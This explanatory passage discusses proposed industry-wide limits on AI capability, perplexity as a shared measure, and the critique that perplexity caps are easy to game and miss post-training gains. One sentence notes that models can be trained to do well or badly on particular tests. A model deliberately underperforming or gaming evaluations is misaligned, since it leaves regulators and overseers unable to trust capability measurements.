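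A shared limit on AI needs a shared measure, and in November Pachocki suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a typical probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4. If the probability is one-half, its perplexity is 2. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

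The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which works only if the regulator can measure what it is capping. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed that problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

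Bengio and colleagues report that models' gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, which supports Kaplan. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore slow the part of development that is easiest to measure while the rest continued. Adding tests of what models can do would help, but companies can train models to do well or badly on particular tests.

An agreement among a few companies would also bind only those that signed it. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined. AI companies have no comparable power over a competitor that refuses to join, so an enforceable limit would probably need governments, including those of the United States and China.
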